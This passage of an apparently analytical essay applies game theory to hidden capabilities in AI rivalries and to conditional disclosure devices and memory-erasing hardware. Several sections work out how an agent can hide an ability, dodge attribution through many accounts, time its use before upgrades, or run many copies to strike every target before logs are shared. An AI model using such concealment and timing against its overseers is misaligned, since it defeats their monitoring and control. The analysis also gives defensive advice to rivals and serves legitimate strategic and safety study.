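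The model assumes that both sides start from the same prior. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that AI can't be counted like planes or missiles and that assessments of its capabilities are often wrong, so different parties will probably disagree about the balance of power. Such mistakes can lower either side's payoff. If the rival is 80% sure of state 1 when the true odds are even, Kohlberg's rule caps the agent's average payoff at 0.4 in state 1 and 6.4 in state 2. The agent can reach both caps by trying A in a fifth of the rounds, which earns it 3.4 on average instead of 2.5. The agent can also misjudge the rival's beliefs. If it tosses a coin because it thinks the rival is undecided, when the rival has good reason to be 80% sure of state 1, it earns 1 per round instead of the 1.6 it could have had.

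In the extreme case, the rival has never imagined the ability, so the agent can keep using it until the rival thinks of it.

An agent that acts through many accounts, or whose attacks nobody can trace, is hard to observe, so it can use its secret for longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) predicts that AI will make some attacks, including sophisticated cyberattacks, very difficult to attribute. Visible damage shortens the time the agent can use its secret, because the first break-in the rival notices reveals the state to it.

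Suppose the agent meets 100 rivals once each, and all of them have the same two defences. If the rivals tell each other nothing, each meeting is a one-round game, so the agent should use its ability every time, for an expected total of 500. If each rival can read the logs of earlier meetings, the agent is playing the 100-round game again and can expect at most about 256. Pahl shows that the loss can be even larger when the games differ and the agent has to reveal the state in one of them.

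Logs protect only rivals that have not yet met the agent, though. An agent that can run 100 copies of itself may approach all 100 rivals in the same round and collect its 500 before anyone has a record to share. When a secret works against many targets, using it on all of them at once is like playing the last round, because the agent has no later gains to lose by revealing it.

**Upgrades and replacements.** A secret about a system can become useless when the system changes, and an agent that knows the date in advance can use the secret just before then. Suppose the rival replaces both defences every ten rounds, and each time the agent can defeat one of the new ones, chosen at random. The agent can then hide its ability for nine rounds and use it in the tenth, which earns it 2.75 per round. It can earn the same amount if the rival keeps its defences but replaces its own agents every ten rounds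 and gives the new ones no records. If the rival made either change at random, with a 1 in 10 chance each round, the agent could earn at most 2.57 per round. A rival that wants to waste as little as possible should therefore pass on its records and keep its maintenance dates secret.

Changes in the agent's own abilities help it only if they come quickly relative to the time between rounds. A new model every few months is rapid change for two governments that review their budgets once a year, but hardly any change for two programs that interact every second.

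The model also assumes that nobody can prevent a change of state, which may be its least realistic assumption when applied to AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that a lead of several months could bring a massive strategic advantage, and that this could provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. A side that expects to fall behind permanently is in much the same position as a player in the last round, so it has reason to use any capabilities it has kept secret.

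According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), the parties in most real interactions have aims that are neither identical nor completely opposed. Private information never hurts its holder in a zero-sum game, but it can when interests overlap. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) describes an AI that knows whether a defender is strong and can publicly prove it to an attacker, who chooses between a major attack, a minor one and none.

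For example, suppose the defender is strong with probability 0.6, and an attacker who can't tell whether it is strong makes a minor attack that causes it a loss of 1. If the AI can prove strength, it does so for every strong defender, and the attacker leaves them alone. The attacker then infers that silent defenders are weak and launches a major attack on them, causing a loss of 10. The average loss rises from 1 to 4. The defender would be better off on average if the AI could bind itself to say nothing, but the attacker won't believe a non-binding promise of silence, because a strong defender always gains by speaking.

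Shared interests can also make a secret last. *Trust and Betrayals* (2020) analyses a seller whose costs are private and who needs buyers to trust her. Each time she profits from what buyers don't know, she reveals something about her costs. Yet in some equilibria, every type except the lowest-cost one can do this any number of times and still keep an informational advantage. The limit on how much beliefs can move rules this out in the no-revelation game.

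### Showing a secret on conditions

If both sides would gain from a settlement, the agent might want to show its ability to the rival without losing it. Inspections often can't do this. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) cites work by Coe and Vaynman, who see the conflict between proving compliance and protecting military secrets as a main reason arms control fails. The paper adds that inspectors are more likely to see such secrets when a technology is closely integrated with everything else, as AI is likely to be.

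DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give an example with two countries that dispute a territory. The second country's army may be weak or strong, and it is vulnerable in one of two places. The first country would gain from a surprise attack on the right place but lose more by attacking the wrong one, so it won't guess. Inspectors who came to assess the army's strength would also find the vulnerable place. The second country may therefore refuse to let them in even if its army is strong, and the two can end up at war because the first country is still unsure of that strength.

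DiGiovanni and Clifton let each side hand its decisions to a device that can read the other side's device. Each device discloses its side's secret and carries out an agreed settlement if the other is set to do the same. Otherwise, it discloses nothing to the other side and switches to a punishment. They prove that such devices can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could expect under punishment, including every such outcome in which no player could do better without another doing worse. The joint plans of Aumann, Maschler and Stearns had to make lying unprofitable, but these settlements don't, because the devices check the disclosure itself.

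Fearon's $100 dispute shows what this could be worth. The rival ran a 10% risk of war because it couldn't tell whether the other country had a secret plan, and showing the plan would have let the rival prepare. Suppose the rival's device must pay $75 if it is shown a real plan and $25 otherwise, and can't make preparations in either case. Then war never happens, the rival's expected payoff rises from $66 to $70, and the country with the plan loses nothing by showing it. A slightly higher payment would leave both better off.

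Two programs that each wait to see what the other will do could wait forever. DiGiovanni and Clifton avoid this by using a shared random signal to select a small fraction of cases in which each program cooperates without checking. A cheating program can sometimes exploit this, but if the fraction is 1%, it gains at most about 2% of the largest possible payoff.

Parts of this already work in simpler settings. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that read one another's code before choosing a move, and repeated play brought them close to an equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that see each other only partly, for instance because they can question a model but not inspect its weights. Its experiments used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player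 gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. More transparency led to more cooperation. However, no player in that game has private information about the payoffs, so the agents had nothing to lose by being read.

An agent that shows its code to a rival may give away its secret, because the rival may find it there. The repeated-game results suggest that the agent could publish its rules and withhold only the state and its private random draws, since a non-revealing strategy, or a single opening lottery, keeps its guarantee even if the rival knows the strategy in full. DiGiovanni and Clifton make a similar proposal for software, with the strategy in one module and the private information in another. They also suggest that copies of the agents inspect each other inside a sealed system, which deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything that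 another agent's device has refused to disclose. Each side would still have to prove that it runs the code it showed, and developers would probably have to coordinate before separately trained agents could understand each other's commitments.

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) relies more heavily on deletion. In one example, each country sends a general to inspect the other's weapons and negotiate, and both generals then forget what they saw. People can't promise to forget, but an AI agent could run on hardware that erases its memory and proves to outsiders which program it ran. Such hardware exists, although researchers have extracted data from it by measuring timing and memory use.

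The uninformed side can even gain by forgetting, which never happens in a zero-sum game. Schlegel and Sun describe a shop that sells to the same customer on two days and knows only that the most he will pay is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, a customer willing to pay a lot may refuse a price he would otherwise accept, to avoid a higher one on the second day. The shop then earns an average total of 0.45. If it commits to forgetting, the customer has no reason to hide how much he would pay, and the shop earns 0.5.

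Deletion can't fully hide private knowledge that affects the outcome of a negotiation. If the rival pays $75 only when there is a war plan, the payment reveals that the plan exists, no matter what the hardware erases. The rival doesn't learn how the plan works, so it can't easily prepare for it, and that may be enough protection in a single negotiation. But in a long series of negotiations, the rival starts the next one certain that the plan exists.
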